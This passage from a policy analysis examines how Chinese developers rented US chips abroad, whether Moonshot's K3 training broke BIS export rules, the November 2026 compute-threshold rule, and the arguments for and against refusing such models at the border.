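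Renting chips abroad was common and done openly. According to TechSpot, US rules barred direct exports of the best chips to China but did not stop non-Chinese operators in permitted countries from buying them and selling cloud access to them. A data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted by China Money Network, said the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it".

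A prosecutor could still argue that K3's training was unlawful. In May 2025 BIS warned of possible consequences for companies that let Chinese developers train models on US chips. And the 2025 rule, which TechSpot says would have made such rentals a violation, had not been repealed when Moonshot trained K3. But a court might be skeptical of a case built on a rule that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce. Morrison Foerster calls the November 2026 rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable".

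The law is clearer for future models. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting a cluster between sites.

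Data centres that already provided this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The same rental could therefore be arguably lawful in June 2026 and clearly unlawful a year later. An authority would have to know when the training took place, which it cannot determine from the traces or the chip type.

### The case for a border rule

The best argument for a border rule is that it could reach developers that fines can't. A Chinese company may ignore an American penalty, but it can't make American cloud hosts run its model. The rule would also address the problem that a developer caught doing a forbidden training run still keeps what it gained.

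This benefit is proportionally larger when detection is more likely. Without the rule, the penalty needed to deter a breach has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. If refusal takes away half the gain once a breach is detected, the necessary penalty falls by half the gain. With a 50% chance of detection, it drops from 2 times the gain to 1.5 times. With a 10% chance, it drops only from 10 times to 9.5 times. A border rule is therefore useful alongside good verification but does little to make up for its absence.

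BIS came closest to making the official case in 2025, when it treated weights as a product of the chips behind them. The argument still has some force, because it is odd for a state to restrict chips over the models they can produce and then welcome those models. A rule would also give developers a commercial reason to keep signed records and accept audits, which most of them now lack. A government could begin with its own purchases. Its suppliers are used to proving things about their products, and a developer refused by mistake would lose one contract. The government could treat a Blackwell trace as grounds for asking questions, and refuse the model only if the developer would not answer them.

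### The case against

Opponents of the 2025 rule would probably object to this one for similar reasons. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the Trump administration rejected that rule as a burden on American companies and an insult to friendly countries, and that Nvidia opposed it from the start. A border rule would add costs for companies that use foreign models. DoorDash, the delivery company, gives its simpler work to Kimi, and its technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the result was "better quality, cheaper cost". Tech Policy Press also objects that nobody can contain an open-weight model after it is published. Refusing K3 would stop many legitimate businesses from using it, but not a determined criminal or a foreign army.

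The evidence is also weakest on whether anyone broke the law, which is the question a fair decision most needs to settle. If an authority refused K3 based on what is known now, it would be punishing Moonshot on suspicion.

Even a perfectly enforced rule on chips might achieve little for safety. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022". DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model on Huawei's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long warned that export controls encourage this kind of competition. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but these plans fit his prediction. A rule that barred only models trained on illegally obtained Nvidia chips would admit models trained on Chinese chips, however dangerous they were.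 It would also give Chinese developers that want to sell abroad another reason to stop using the chips that American officials know how to track.
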